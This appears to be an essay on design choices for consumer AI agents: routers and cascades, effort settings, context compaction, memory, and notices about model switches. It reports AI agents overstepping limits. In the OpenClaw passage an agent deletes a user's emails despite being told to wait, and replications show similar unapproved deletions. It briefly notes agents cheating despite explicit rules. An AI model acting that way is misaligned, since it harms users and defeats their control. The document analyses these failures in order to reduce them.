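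A cascade runs a cheaper model first, checks its answer, and calls a stronger model only if the answer fails the check. *Towards Fair and Comprehensive Evaluation of Routers in Collaborative LLM Systems* (2026) compares several signs that an answer may be wrong, including the model's rating of its own answer and the probabilities it gave to the words it wrote. Even a crude check can help. In *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need*, Iacobacci, Qian and colleagues (2025) gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, 30 competition mathematics problems with 4,000 tokens of reasoning for each. It solved 47 per cent. When they asked the model whether its answer was probably right, and let it try again if not, it solved six more problems, raising the score to 67 per cent, though the second attempts used extra tokens.

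Cascades suit some of a consumer agent's tasks better than others. People with hard requests wait for both models, which matters less for an overnight task than in a live chat. The check also has to come before any step the agent can't reverse, because a stronger model can rewrite a poor draft but can't unsend an email that the cheap model sent to the wrong shop.

A single adaptive model, such as Claude with adaptive thinking, needs no handover. According to Anthropic's *自適應思考*, a Chinese-language guide for developers, Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always reasons before answering at high effort, but at lower levels it may skip reasoning on questions it judges simple. It can also reason between tool calls, so it can think more when a search turns up four refunds. Developers have less direct control than they used to. According to AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, Claude Fable 5.1 and several related models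 reject any request that sets a fixed budget of reasoning tokens. Developers instead choose an effort level, and the model decides how much to reason.

Automatic selection relies on the model to judge what a task needs, which is a different skill from doing the task. *Select-then-Solve* (2026) tested models that chose their own way of working, such as answering directly or using tools in a loop. GPT-5 scored 67.1 per cent, better than when it always answered directly. Qwen3-30B, a smaller model, scored 27.5 per cent, well below its score for direct answers. The weaker models mostly chose tools, even for questions that only required knowledge. This is a problem for products that use cheap models to save money, because those models are the worst at judging what a task needs.

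### When the stronger option is worth it

One rule covers all of these designs. The software should use the stronger option, whether that is a better model or more effort, when the expected gain in success multiplied by the value of success exceeds the extra cost and delay:

*(p₂ − p₁) · V > C + D*

Here *p₂* and *p₁* are the chances that the stronger and weaker options succeed, *V* is what a success is worth to the user, *C* is the extra cost, and *D* is the value the user loses by waiting longer.

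An invented example shows what a router gains and loses. Of 1,000 requests, 100 are hard and the rest are easy. The weak model solves 40 per cent of the hard requests and 98 per cent of the easy ones. The strong model solves 85 per cent of the hard requests and 99 per cent of the easy ones, but costs five times as much per request. The router sends 80 per cent of the hard requests and 10 per cent of the easy ones to the strong model.

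| Arrangement | Correct answers | Calls to the strong model | Cost (weak call = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak model only | 922 | 0% | 1,000 |
| Router | 959 | 17% | 1,680 |
| Strong model only | 976 | 100% | 5,000 |

The router achieves about two-thirds of the possible improvement for 17 per cent of the extra cost, which explains why companies like routers. But more than half of the requests it sends to the strong model are easy, and the strong model gets about one more of them right than the weak model would. The router also leaves 20 hard requests with the weak model, which gets 12 of them wrong, while the strong model would have got three wrong. Users can't identify the nine extra errors, because those answers have the same friendly tone as the other 991 and don't show that a better model was available.

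The value of a correct answer matters as much as the difficulty of the request. Suppose the strong model costs an extra five cents, including the cost of delay. It is worth using on a hard request if a correct answer is worth more than 11 cents, and on an easy one if a correct answer is worth more than $5. The router can only estimate the chance that a request is hard. If that chance is *h*, the strong model raises the probability of a correct answer by 0.01 + 0.44*h* on average. For an answer worth $1, the router should use the strong model whenever *h* is above 9 per cent. The threshold rises to 55 per cent for an answer worth 20 cents, and for one worth $10 the router should always use the strong model.

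Software can roughly estimate how difficult a request is, but it has little information about the value of a good answer. The standard method doesn't try to estimate value. *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev, 2024) showed that the best router picks the model with the highest estimated quality minus λ times its estimated cost. The number λ (lambda) takes the place of 1/*V*, but the operator sets it so that total spending fits a budget. If a product uses one λ for everyone, it treats a question about a lease and a request for a dinner suggestion the same way when they look equally hard. The paper also found that good results depend on good estimates of quality. A router needs these estimates before the model answers, and a cascade needs them afterwards.

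Other researchers let the user influence the trade-off. In *e1*, Kleinman, Trager and colleagues (2025) use nearly the same formula, reward minus λ times the tokens used, but expect users to choose λ according to how much they value the task. In *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026), the user gives a direction, such as "cheaper", and the software drops the models that don't fit. A consumer agent could do this without mentioning models. A user who says "be careful with this one, I'm signing tomorrow" has told the router roughly what *V* is, and a good router should use that.

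### How well routers choose

Researchers have proposed dozens of routing methods, and in 2026 two large comparisons found that the best ones perform almost identically. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 of them on five benchmarks. The top five differed by 0.22 percentage points on average. The simple method of looking up similar past requests scored 76.95 per cent, against 77.01 for the best. A perfect router, which knows in advance which models will answer each question correctly, would have scored 10 to 30 points more than the best real one. When the researchers used ten times as much training data and improved how eight of the routers processed requests, accuracy rose by only 1.24 points.

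Part of that gap could be luck, since a perfect router gets credit whenever any model happens to guess right. Lu and colleagues checked this on their own benchmark by taking ten answers from each model and using the majority result. The perfect router's score barely changed, from 82.7 to 81.7 per cent. Hard questions, which at most three of the nine models could answer, made up 14 per cent of the total but caused 65 per cent of the gap. Routers tend to send them to the model that is best on average, but often a different model has the right answer.

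Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouterBench*, reached similar results with 33 models and 21 sets of questions. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) brings together their figures for small models of similar size. Random choice scored 48.8 per cent, the best single model 68.0, the best router 71.9 and a perfect router 91.6. Assigning the best model to each set of questions, with hindsight, scored 73.1. The best routers come close to this score, so they are probably responding more to the subject, such as mathematics or programming, than to each question's difficulty.

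Li and colleagues also tested routers on 13 leading models with different prices, which is closer to what a company faces. Several routers, including the commercial service OpenRouter, neither beat the best single model on accuracy nor reliably saved money at the same accuracy. A company that routes only between its own cheap and expensive models has an easier problem, because the expensive model is usually at least as good and the router only has to identify difficult requests. Even so, a single well-chosen model is a strong alternative to a router. Anthropic's decision to design Duet around one model therefore looks sensible. A designer who wants a router should first show that it beats the simplest alternative on the product's own tasks.

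These studies compare routers with fixed models, random choice and perfect choice. They don't compare them with people using a menu, who know how much a task matters to them but little about the models. For some everyday tasks, the choice of model may not matter much. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) tested this with people searching for live events, randomly giving chat users either an older small model, gpt-4.1-mini, or one of two much newer ones. The newer models brought no detectable improvement. The interface mattered more. People browsing without a particular event in mind valued what they found $15.89 less with chat than with ordinary filters.

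A router can also choose the model that suits the provider rather than the user. *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs* (Mahmood, 2026) analyses this as a game between the two. The provider picks a standard or a reasoning model and pays for each attempt. The user pays a fixed subscription price, so another attempt only means more waiting. After each failure, the user decides whether to try again or give up.

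Users and providers can have reasons to prefer different models. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the standard model takes 10 seconds and succeeds 40 per cent of the time, while the reasoning model takes 20 seconds and succeeds 85 per cent of the time. A user who retries until the task succeeds waits an average of 25 seconds with the standard model and 23.5 with the reasoning model, so they should prefer the reasoning model. But if each attempt costs the provider 1 unit with the standard model and 3 with the reasoning model, the average cost per success is 2.5 units with the standard model and 3.5 with the reasoning model, so the provider prefers the standard model.

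Mahmood also found that when frustrated users are unlikely to cancel, a provider can save money by deliberately slowing its models down so that people give up sooner. The result is theoretical, and it assumes that users know the routing policy and can see when an answer is wrong. Users of a consumer agent are worse off if they can't spot wrong answers, because someone who doesn't notice a mistake neither tries again nor cancels, so the mistake costs the provider nothing.

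### Whether effort settings work as labelled

People who raise an effort setting expect more reasoning and better results, but they don't always get more reasoning. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) prompted two Qwen3 models to keep their reasoning on school mathematics problems to a certain length. Qwen3-8B used 433 tokens on average when asked for 256, and 735 when asked for 1,024. Both models drifted towards a length that suited the problem. Accuracy stayed roughly flat, so requesting longer reasoning didn't improve results, while requesting shorter reasoning saved fewer tokens than it should have.

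A model can learn to follow such requests. In e1, the prompt also contains a sentence such as "Let's spend 60% effort", but Kleinman and colleagues trained their models to act on it. They rewarded a correct answer only if it stayed under a length limit, which rose with the requested percentage and with the usual length of correct answers to that problem. The models ignored the percentage at first and gradually learned to respond to it. After calibration on 45 sample problems, their token use was off by 11 per cent on average and their accuracy by 4 per cent. The models were fairly small and had been trained on mathematics. Still, a relative scale suits a consumer product, because a user who wants half the usual effort needn't know how many tokens the task takes.

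Anthropic's *Steering thinking* draws the same distinction for Claude. It recommends lowering the effort level before using the prompt to discourage reasoning, because effort is a calibrated control and the effect of a prompt depends on its wording.

A fixed limit may have no effect if the model never reaches it. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 write programs for simulated robots with a reasoning budget of either 32,000 or 4,000 tokens per call. A typical call used only about 400 tokens, and the sessions under the two budgets were indistinguishable. When writing the first version of a program, the model used a median of 17,800 reasoning tokens in total with the large budget and 18,600 with the small one. The results table labels the settings "high" and "low", which suggests a test of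 effort, but Chen and colleagues advise treating them as repeated samples of one model.

Other settings do change how much a model reasons. In *HexaShell* (2026), which also tests agents that control robots, extra-high effort used 2.4 to 3.3 times as many reasoning tokens per call as high effort. Some labels are duplicates, though. *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that analyse company data, notes that Gemini 3.8 Flash treats extra-high as high and Kimi K3 treats medium as high. A product with a four-step slider for such a model has at least one step that has the same effect as another.

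The second expectation, better results, holds for most strong recent models. In Argo-Bench, the GPT-6 and Claude models with an effort setting improved with each increase in effort. There are exceptions, however. *CaveBench* (2026) has models work out sequences of six physical events, and *CLASHarness* (2026) has them operate a computer within 20 steps. *OpenRUA* (2026) uses GPT-6 Astra, the model that ran dots at launch, to control a robot. The table gives the average score for Argo-Bench and the percentage of complete successes for the others.

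| Test | Model | Low | Medium | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *CaveBench* | GPT-6.1 Sol | 59.5 | 67.0 | 74.0 |
| *CaveBench* | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 21.5 | 8.0 |
| *Argo-Bench* | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.3 | 26.9 | 26.2 |
| *CLASHarness* | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.5 | – | 3.0 |
| *OpenRUA* | GPT-6 Astra | – | 62.5 | 69.0 |

In CLASHarness, high effort helped five of ten models, made no difference to four and harmed only Gemini 3.5 Flash. That model got stuck in repetitive reasoning and reached the 20-step limit in 92 per cent of its failures. Consumer agents also have limits on steps, time and context, so a designer can't assume that more effort is the safe choice. High effort can also cost less. In OpenRUA, it made the model write more at each turn, but the average cost of an attempt fell from $11.80 to $10.00, presumably because the model needed fewer turns.

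An average improvement can also hide losses. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), a model called Inkling solved 16 more questions at medium effort than at low effort. It gained 21 questions and lost five, failing all four attempts at each of the five. A footnote points out that higher effort helps on average, but individual users don't receive the average result. Someone whose weekly report fails at the higher setting could reasonably conclude that the setting is broken.

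More effort tends to help weaker models most. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tested whether models could tell which meaning of a word a sentence uses. Going from the lowest to the highest effort added only 0.6 points to GPT-5.5's score, but it raised the much weaker GPT-5 Nano's from 77.0 to 84.3. Nano still scored far below GPT-5.5 at its lowest effort (95.0), so more effort can't always replace a better model.

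The results that matter most for consumer agents concern badly written requests, which gained more from extra reasoning than well-written ones did. McCammon (2025), in *TimeStampEval*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to find quotations in long transcripts and gave it a generous reasoning budget, of which it used only 600 to 850 tokens. Reasoning raised accuracy from about 37 per cent to between 72 and 77 per cent with a poorly arranged prompt, and from 89 to about 95 per cent with a well-arranged one. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found a similar pattern on one programming task. An agent working from the original, loosely written bug report succeeded 47 per cent of the time at low effort and 99 per cent at high effort. With structured instructions, it almost always succeeded at every effort level. Effort made little difference on most of the other tasks.

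Users of consumer agents write requests like "sort out the shoe refund", not structured instructions. Benchmarks with tidy prompts therefore probably understate how much higher effort helps these users, and a low default does the most harm to those least likely to know that effort settings exist. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) advises developers to start at medium or high, measure the gain from the next level on representative tasks, and move up only if the gain justifies the cost. This is good advice for consumer agents too, if the representative tasks include vague requests.

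Effort affects tool use and communication as well as reasoning. Anthropic says that at lower levels Claude tends to make fewer tool calls and confirm finished work briefly, while at higher levels it may explain its plan first and summarise changes in detail. Given four refund emails, a low-effort agent might open one where a high-effort agent opens all four, and it might also tell the user less about what it did.

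### The Claude Code default of spring 2026

The best-documented case of a company changing a default effort level comes from Claude Code. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 there in February 2026, it set the default to high. Some users complained that the model used too many tokens and occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default to medium. Anthropic later explained in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that, in its own tests, medium had been slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks.

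Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. The most widely shared analysis appears to be by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*). The analysis found that Claude used to read several files before changing anything but now started editing much sooner, and called Claude "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Many people suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and was quietly saving it. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, denied that the company had watered the model down, and said that the lower default was a response to user feedback and that a pop-up had announced it.

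Anthropic restored the higher default on 7 April and published its explanation later that month. It turned out that three changes had overlapped:

| In effect | Change | Models affected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 March to 7 April | Default effort lowered from high to medium | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| 26 March to 10 April | A fault kept deleting earlier reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
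| 16 to 20 April | An instruction told the model to keep its messages short | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The fault was unrelated to effort, but to users it looked much like an effort problem. Claude kept working but lost track of why it had made earlier choices, so it seemed forgetful and repeated itself. The instruction about short messages had passed weeks of internal testing, and only a broader set of tests revealed a 3 per cent drop on one evaluation.

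The lower default therefore can't account for all the complaints. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, told followers that Claude Code had been "extremely sloppy" for two weeks even with effort set to the maximum. The default didn't apply to him, and the timing fits the reasoning fault, though that link is an inference. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first found the reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and its internal tests didn't reproduce the problems. Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints were "grounded in real problems" and that the models themselves weren't the cause.

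Anthropic called the lower default "the wrong tradeoff" after users said they would rather start with more intelligence and choose less effort for simple tasks. Their feedback is good evidence about programmers, who can often see that code is wrong and then have to repair it, but weaker evidence about people who want a restaurant recommendation. The free ChatGPT users who apparently disliked waiting for reasoning models wanted the opposite, so neither group's preference should decide the default for a consumer agent.

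### The same change with and without a visible setting

Claude Code showed users a message when its default effort changed from high to medium, and later added a notice at start-up and an effort selector beside the prompt. Users could return to high effort with one command. Anthropic reports that most still stayed on medium after these additions. Some may have been satisfied with it, but this also fits the general evidence that people keep defaults.

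Nolan reported in mid-April that subscribers to Anthropic's Pro plan who used the desktop app or Cowork, its agent for office work, couldn't change the default effort at all. To them, a lower default looks like an agent that answers a little faster, checks a little less and makes a few more mistakes. A weaker model, a fault like the one in March, a switch because of a usage limit, or a week of unusually difficult work could cause the same symptoms.

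Papailiopoulos could at least rule out the default effort setting as the cause, because the work was still sloppy with effort at the maximum. Users without the setting can't run that test, and they can't tell from results whether effort is the cause either. In an invented example, a change in effort lowers an agent's success rate from 90 to 85 per cent. Someone who gives it five tasks a day would see about one extra failure every four days. To be reasonably sure by the usual statistical standards that the rate had fallen, they would need to record about 680 tasks before the change and 680 after it, which would take more than four months on each side. Few people would keep count for so long, and most wouldn't spot every failure.

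A visible setting can also protect people who never change it. Anthropic restored high effort for everyone because some users noticed the change, knew what to call it and complained. If a consumer agent hides effort from all its users, the company gets either no such complaints or only vague ones that the agent has got worse. It then has to find the problem through its own tests, and Anthropic's tests initially missed this one.

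## Managing context and memory on the user's behalf

The software that picks the model for a request also selects the text that model receives. This hardly matters for a single refund email, because everything fits into the context. A task that runs for days produces more text than the model can take in, so the software has to leave some out. Users of a consumer agent seldom choose what is left out or see it happen.

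Suppose someone cancelling a family holiday tells an agent, "Get our money back from the airline, the hotel and the tour company. No vouchers. Don't write to the airline until I've phoned them." The first sentence states the goal. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls the other two side constraints, which are instructions that rule out some ways of reaching the goal without changing it.

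### Where an instruction can go missing

That message is about 30 tokens long. Over the next two weeks, the agent reads booking confirmations, cancellation terms and replies from three companies. By the time the context holds 100,000 tokens, the user's message makes up about 0.03 per cent of it.

Agents usually compact the conversation into a summary when the context is 90 to 95 per cent full, according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026). Ordinary Claude chats have worked this way since November 2025, when Anthropic announced conversations of unlimited length, with some exceptions (*Release notes*, 2026). The instruction about the airline can go wrong at five points.

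| Stage | What can happen to "Don't write to the airline until I've phoned them" |
| --- | --- |
| Emails and tool results accumulate | The model overlooks the instruction, although it is still in the context |
| First compaction | The summary omits the instruction, or turns it into "Next: write to the airline" |
| Later compactions | The model summarises its own summary, so an omitted instruction has no way back |
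| Saving to memory | The agent saves nothing, or saves a broader rule such as "phones airlines before writing" |
| Using memory later | The agent holds back an urgent email to a different airline next spring |

A summary that distorts an instruction can be worse than one that omits it. An agent with no instruction about the airline might still ask before emailing it, but an agent whose summary lists the email as the next step has a reason to send it.

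### The OpenClaw inbox

The best-known case of a lost instruction involved Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, who works on making AI systems behave as people intend. In February 2026, Yue asked OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, to suggest which emails in an inbox to archive or delete. Yue added "don't action until I tell you to", but OpenClaw began deleting emails anyway.

Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's posts and described the screenshot. The agent was running commands to delete emails in bulk, including one to delete everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of emails to keep. Yue sent four messages between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m., three of them telling it to stop, and then ran to the computer to halt it. By Yue's account, the same request had worked well on a small test inbox. The real one was so large that it triggered compaction, and the instruction to wait was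 lost.

That explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. Before the incident, Yue had searched OpenClaw's instruction files for lines telling the agent to be proactive and deleted those that turned up. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue as saying that one might have been missed, and that this still had to be worked out.

OpenClaw is a technical tool rather than a simplified one. It ran on Yue's own computer, executed commands there and took standing instructions from files that Yue knew how to edit. Hidden settings therefore can't explain the failure, which required just a long task and an instruction that existed only in the chat. Consumer agents encourage both. The test inbox was too small to fill the context, so testing on it gave false reassurance, and people who try out a consumer agent on a few emails will be misled in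 the same way.

Wang and colleagues recreated the situation with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and a summarising prompt chosen to match the incident. They ran 100 sessions, combining each of 20 random starting points with each of five follow-up messages, such as "continue". The agent never deleted anything before compaction, but afterwards it deleted email without approval in 30 sessions.

The summary had kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions, and two of those ended in deletions. Of the 75 sessions in which the instruction was missing, 28 ended in deletions. In the other 47, nothing was deleted, so a real user would have had no sign of a problem and might have trusted the agent with a bigger job next time.

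Repeating the instruction right after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, so a reminder helps, but users can't rely on it even if they know when to give one.

### How much compaction loses

Estimates of how many instructions remain after a conversation is compacted differ widely. Wang and colleagues inserted instructions into conversations of about 100,000 tokens and had several programs compact them. On average, only 17 per cent of the instructions remained. Salle and colleagues examined 44 real coding sessions, which are mostly a better test of everyday use, and found that 81 per cent of the users' constraints were still in the next summary.

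Some of the gap comes from the models, since Wang and colleagues mainly tested small open ones, and some comes from the conversations. Instructions were lost most often in a set of ordinary chats, each stitched together from about 128 separate conversations, so the inserted instruction was unrelated to most of the text around it. A coding session usually stays on one project, but a consumer agent's single thread might cover a refund, a dinner booking and a tax question in the same week, so it looks more like the stitched chats. Consumer agents probably keep more than 17 per cent of instructions, because they use much stronger models, but 81 per cent may be too hopeful.

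Compaction also drops some kinds of instruction more often than others. In the coding sessions, it dropped 6 per cent of the instructions about what to build, but 36 per cent of those about how to work and 37 per cent of those about what to leave alone. If the holiday refunds followed the same pattern, compaction would rarely drop the instruction to pursue the hotel, but would drop "no vouchers" more than a third of the time.

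Salle and colleagues suspect that models leave prohibitions out of summaries because they concentrate on what they need to continue, and they can continue without a prohibition. In their experiments, models dropped constraints even though the summarising prompt asked for those that should persist. In one set of tasks, agents had to rebuild an existing program under three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, the first summary omitted about one rule, the tenth nearly two and the thirtieth 2.65. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted far more than Claude Opus 4.6, which never left out all three at once.

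The agents' scores showed little sign that rules had been lost. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about equally well whether they compacted often or rarely, because they could recover their progress by rereading their files. They couldn't recover the rules this way, because the rules weren't in the files. A company that tests compaction by checking whether the agent finishes its tasks could therefore miss the problem. The lost rules don't explain why some agents cheated, though, since those agents had started cheating before the first compaction.

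Users of consumer agents also can't see which model writes the summaries. In a test of reproducing research papers, having the small Claude Haiku 4.5 write them made little difference to Opus 4.6's score but cut GPT-5.4's from 0.59 to 0.43. The summariser also affects whether an agent follows rules. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) paired different summarisers and agents on tasks with a rule to follow. GLM-5.1 broke the rule 7 per cent of the time when it worked from its own summary and 53 per cent when it worked from DeepSeek's. A company that saves money on summaries can therefore make an agent more likely to break rules.

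Chen's wider test covered seven models. None broke a rule while it was in their context, but after one compaction they broke it in 30 per cent of trials. Chen deliberately kept the summaries very short, so rates in everyday use may be lower. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for local rules, such as a $100 spending limit, but by only 6 for general safety norms, such as not revealing someone's social security number. Models have learned the general norms in training, but they can act on a family's objection to vouchers only if someone has told them about it and compaction has kept the text.

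### Tidying the context by hand

Coding agents let users manage much of this themselves. In Claude Code, users can see how full the context is, start a fresh session, or compact the conversation at a convenient moment, such as between two stages of a job. They can also keep standing instructions in a file that the program loads at the start of each session. According to Anthropic's documentation, most of the material loaded at startup reloads automatically after compaction, so a rule in the file outlasts one typed into the conversation.

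Other controls keep unneeded text from entering the context. A helper agent can read large files in its own context and return only a summary. Thurrott's *Anthropic Redesigns Claude App on Desktop for Parallel Agents* reports that Claude's desktop app for coding also has side chats, which draw on the main conversation without adding to it. A user can ask a passing question during a task without diverting the agent from its work.

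Managing agents and their context by hand takes work. In *Duet is the future of chatbot interaction* (fig.blue, 2026), a developer complains of losing track of workstreams, misnaming sessions and having to remember which agent is running where and with what context. The developer also suspects that some agent has done brilliant work that nobody will ever look at. Most people with an everyday task, such as getting a refund for a holiday, would not keep such a system going for long.

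Jeroen Vonk, a Dutch writer who couldn't get access to Claude Duet, tried to build something similar from Claude Code. The comparison in Vonk (2026), *I can't try Claude Duet yet, so I'm building my own*, gives a fair idea of what the consumer product handles for the user. Vonk's version needs a computer that stays on, its separate sessions don't share a memory, and Vonk has to write down when news is worth a message.

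### One thread, or channels that the agent manages

Consumer agents mostly manage context for users through one continuing conversation and automatic memory. Duet's users, for example, never have to decide whether a question about a hotel belongs in a new session.

Duet also has channels, which are threads for separate topics. The agent can create and organise them itself, and they can refer to one another. Fig.blue describes a hierarchy in which the top level has an overview of all the work but little direct access to it, while each channel has more access and a narrower context. The developer grants access to code repositories channel by channel, and so doesn't worry about one project spilling into another.

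Channels should also help Duet retain instructions. A channel that contains only the holiday refunds fills up more slowly than a thread containing everything, and Wang and colleagues found that the software they tested retains instructions better in short contexts. In one of their scenarios, retention was around 90 per cent at 10,000 tokens and fell steadily as the text grew. They did not test Duet, so the benefit for Duet is an inference.

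The user, however, no longer decides which channel a conversation goes in. If the agent opens one channel for the holiday and another for household spending, an instruction such as "no vouchers" might apply in both or only in the first, and the user has no obvious way to tell. Fig.blue also reports threads that ran without being visible and repository access that failed to attach. The review is enthusiastic, but the reviewer is a developer who already arranged agents in much the same way and admits to being an unusually good fit. Someone who has never thought about context might be baffled by channels they didn't create, or might ignore them and talk in the main thread.

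Anthropic is applying the idea more widely. Its *Articles* lists a beta for business customers, dated 30 November 2026, in which people start one conversation and Claude runs the work in parallel threads.

### What the agent remembers, and whether users know

An agent can keep an instruction from being lost in compaction by saving it to memory, outside the conversation, but it may then also apply the instruction where the user never meant it to.

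Since July 2026, Claude has saved memory as separate entries during a conversation instead of writing a daily summary. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* explains that if a user mentions that a deadline has moved to September, the next conversation starts with the new date. Users can read, correct or delete each entry. A mistake applies everywhere until someone corrects it, and the correction then applies everywhere too.

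The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* objects that saving this quickly removes the pause at the end of a conversation, when a user might have decided that the exchange wasn't worth keeping. If someone thinks aloud about leaving a job and then drops the idea, the agent may treat it as a plan.

Several details in Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* run against what people are likely to assume:

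- Deleting a conversation doesn't delete the memories that came from it.
- Users can turn memory off for one chat, but only before sending the first message.
- A chat with memory off shows a crossed-out icon, while a chat with memory on shows none.
- Duet both uses this memory and adds to it, so a remark to the agent can resurface in an ordinary chat.

Many users probably have only a rough idea of what Claude remembers. Claude saves most entries without a notice, and the list of entries is in the settings, where few people are likely to look, judging by the Microsoft Word users who left their settings unchanged. Anthropic deserves credit for making the list readable, but that doesn't show how many users have read it. The product's design is only indirect evidence of what users know. Researchers could measure this better by asking users what their assistant has stored and comparing their answers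 with the list.

### Storing rules outside the conversation

The most promising remedy is to put standing rules where compaction can't touch them. Chen placed the same rules in different parts of the context and measured how much more often models broke them after compaction:

| Where the rule was | Rise in violations (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| Protected system message, which compaction leaves intact | 0 |
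| User's instruction in the conversation | 50 |
| Memory entry loaded into the conversation | 45 |
| Result from a tool | 33 |

The memory figure matters to designers because a rule saved in memory can still drop out of the conversation. Once the agent loads the rule, it becomes ordinary text that compaction can remove, even if the stored copy is safe. The agent therefore has to insert the rule again after every compaction. When Chen did this, violations returned to zero in the main test, and the reinserted text added about 47 tokens.

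Users of coding agents can write lasting instructions in a file, but a consumer agent has to pick them out of messages such as "oh, and no vouchers". Wang and colleagues used a small model to read each user message and copy any lasting instruction to a separate list, which the agent then added to every summary. More than 90 per cent of the instructions survived, and compliance rose from about 54 per cent to between 93 and 96 per cent. The test offered two possible actions each time, so 54 per cent was barely better than guessing.

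Asking users to phrase their instructions more firmly is a poor substitute. With one summariser, labelling instructions as important constraints raised their survival rate from 9 to only 22 per cent.

A list of rules that only grows will eventually block things the user wants. "Don't write to the airline until I've phoned them", for example, should disappear after the phone call. Each rule therefore needs a scope and, where possible, an end. A model can also fail to follow a rule that is in its context, as happened in two of the 25 inbox sessions where the instruction survived. For deletions and payments, the product needs an approval request that doesn't depend on the model's memory.

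### Editable memory and separate spaces

Rules should be on the same kind of readable page as other memories, preferably above them, since "never accept vouchers" matters more than the hotel's name. They also shouldn't expire unnoticed. Anthropic notes that in some organisations, Claude deletes memory entries that nobody has updated within a set period. That is sensible for old project details but risky for a rule that has worked for a year without needing an edit.

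Separate spaces limit how far a mistake can spread, but only if they really are separate. Vonk reports that Duet's channels share one memory, so even if only one channel has access to a code repository, what the agent learns there may reach other channels. In Claude, new memories made in a project belong to that project, but by default Claude can also refer to them in chats elsewhere. A freelancer with two competing clients would want to prevent this, and would need to know that they can do so by turning off a setting called "Use account memory".

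Separation can also cause the opposite problem, where a correction doesn't apply widely enough. In Anthropic's product for workplace teams, correcting Claude in a thread fixes only that thread, unless someone tells it to save the correction for the whole channel. Consumer agents could ask "Just for this, or always?" when a user gives an instruction that sounds lasting. The brief interruption is worth it to avoid both errors, as long as the agent doesn't ask about every passing remark.

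### Telling people when something important is summarised

Claude already provides a good example of such notices. If a user allows it to remember sensitive topics, such as health or beliefs, it shows a message each time it saves one so the user can review the entry. Compaction could work similarly. The holiday agent might write, "I've condensed our earlier messages. I'm still following these instructions: no vouchers, and no email to the airline until you've phoned." The user could correct the list without knowing what a context is.

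This works only if the agent takes the list from the user's original messages. If it uses the new summary instead, the notice will omit the same instructions the summary did, and the user will have to spot what's missing from a message that looks reliable.

The other difficulty is how often notices would appear. With the lowest threshold that Salle and colleagues tested, the GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run. Nobody would read that many notices, and many would arrive overnight. It makes more sense for the agent to stay silent about routine compactions and show the relevant rule when it is about to do something the rule covers. Yue would then have seen "suggest only, don't act" next to the first request to delete.

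## Telling users when the model or effort changes

Users may find it even harder to notice when an agent switches models than when it condenses an old conversation. Suppose the agent is halfway through the holiday refunds when the user reaches a usage limit. A smaller model takes over and misreads the hotel's cancellation terms, but its draft reply has the same friendly tone as before and the approval card looks the same.

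Companies don't need to announce every switch. A notice is worth the interruption if it would change what the user does, which depends on the reason for the switch.

| Reason for the switch | What a user who knew could do | Notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The request looks easy or hard | Ask for another attempt with more thought | A quiet label is enough |
| A cheaper model saves money | Pick the stronger model, or take the task elsewhere | Yes, before important work |
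| The user has reached a usage limit | Wait, pay more, or save the hard task for later | Yes, before the switch |
| Something has broken | Wait, or recheck work done during the fault | Yes, including afterwards |
| The company is retiring a model | Finish a project, or try routine tasks on the successor | Yes, weeks ahead |
| A safety rule applies | Reword the request, prove who they are, or ask a professional | Yes, at the switch |

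The same test applies to changes in effort. OpenAI accidentally reduced Extended thinking in January 2026. Its *Model Release Notes* mention the reduction in an entry dated 4 February, the day OpenAI reversed it. A subscriber who had used Extended to check a contract in January could have rerun the check, but only if they knew about the reduction.

### Conversations about distress

OpenAI announced its first safety switch in advance. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, published on 2 September 2025, said that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. OpenAI's reason was that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently.

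By the end of the month, GPT-4o users had noticed the change and were angry. Nick Turley replied, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), that ChatGPT might switch models for individual messages when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", and that it would say which model was active when asked. The Decoder pointed out that this covered much more than acute distress. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes a user who called the model menu "basically UI theater" and reports that users couldn't turn the switching off.

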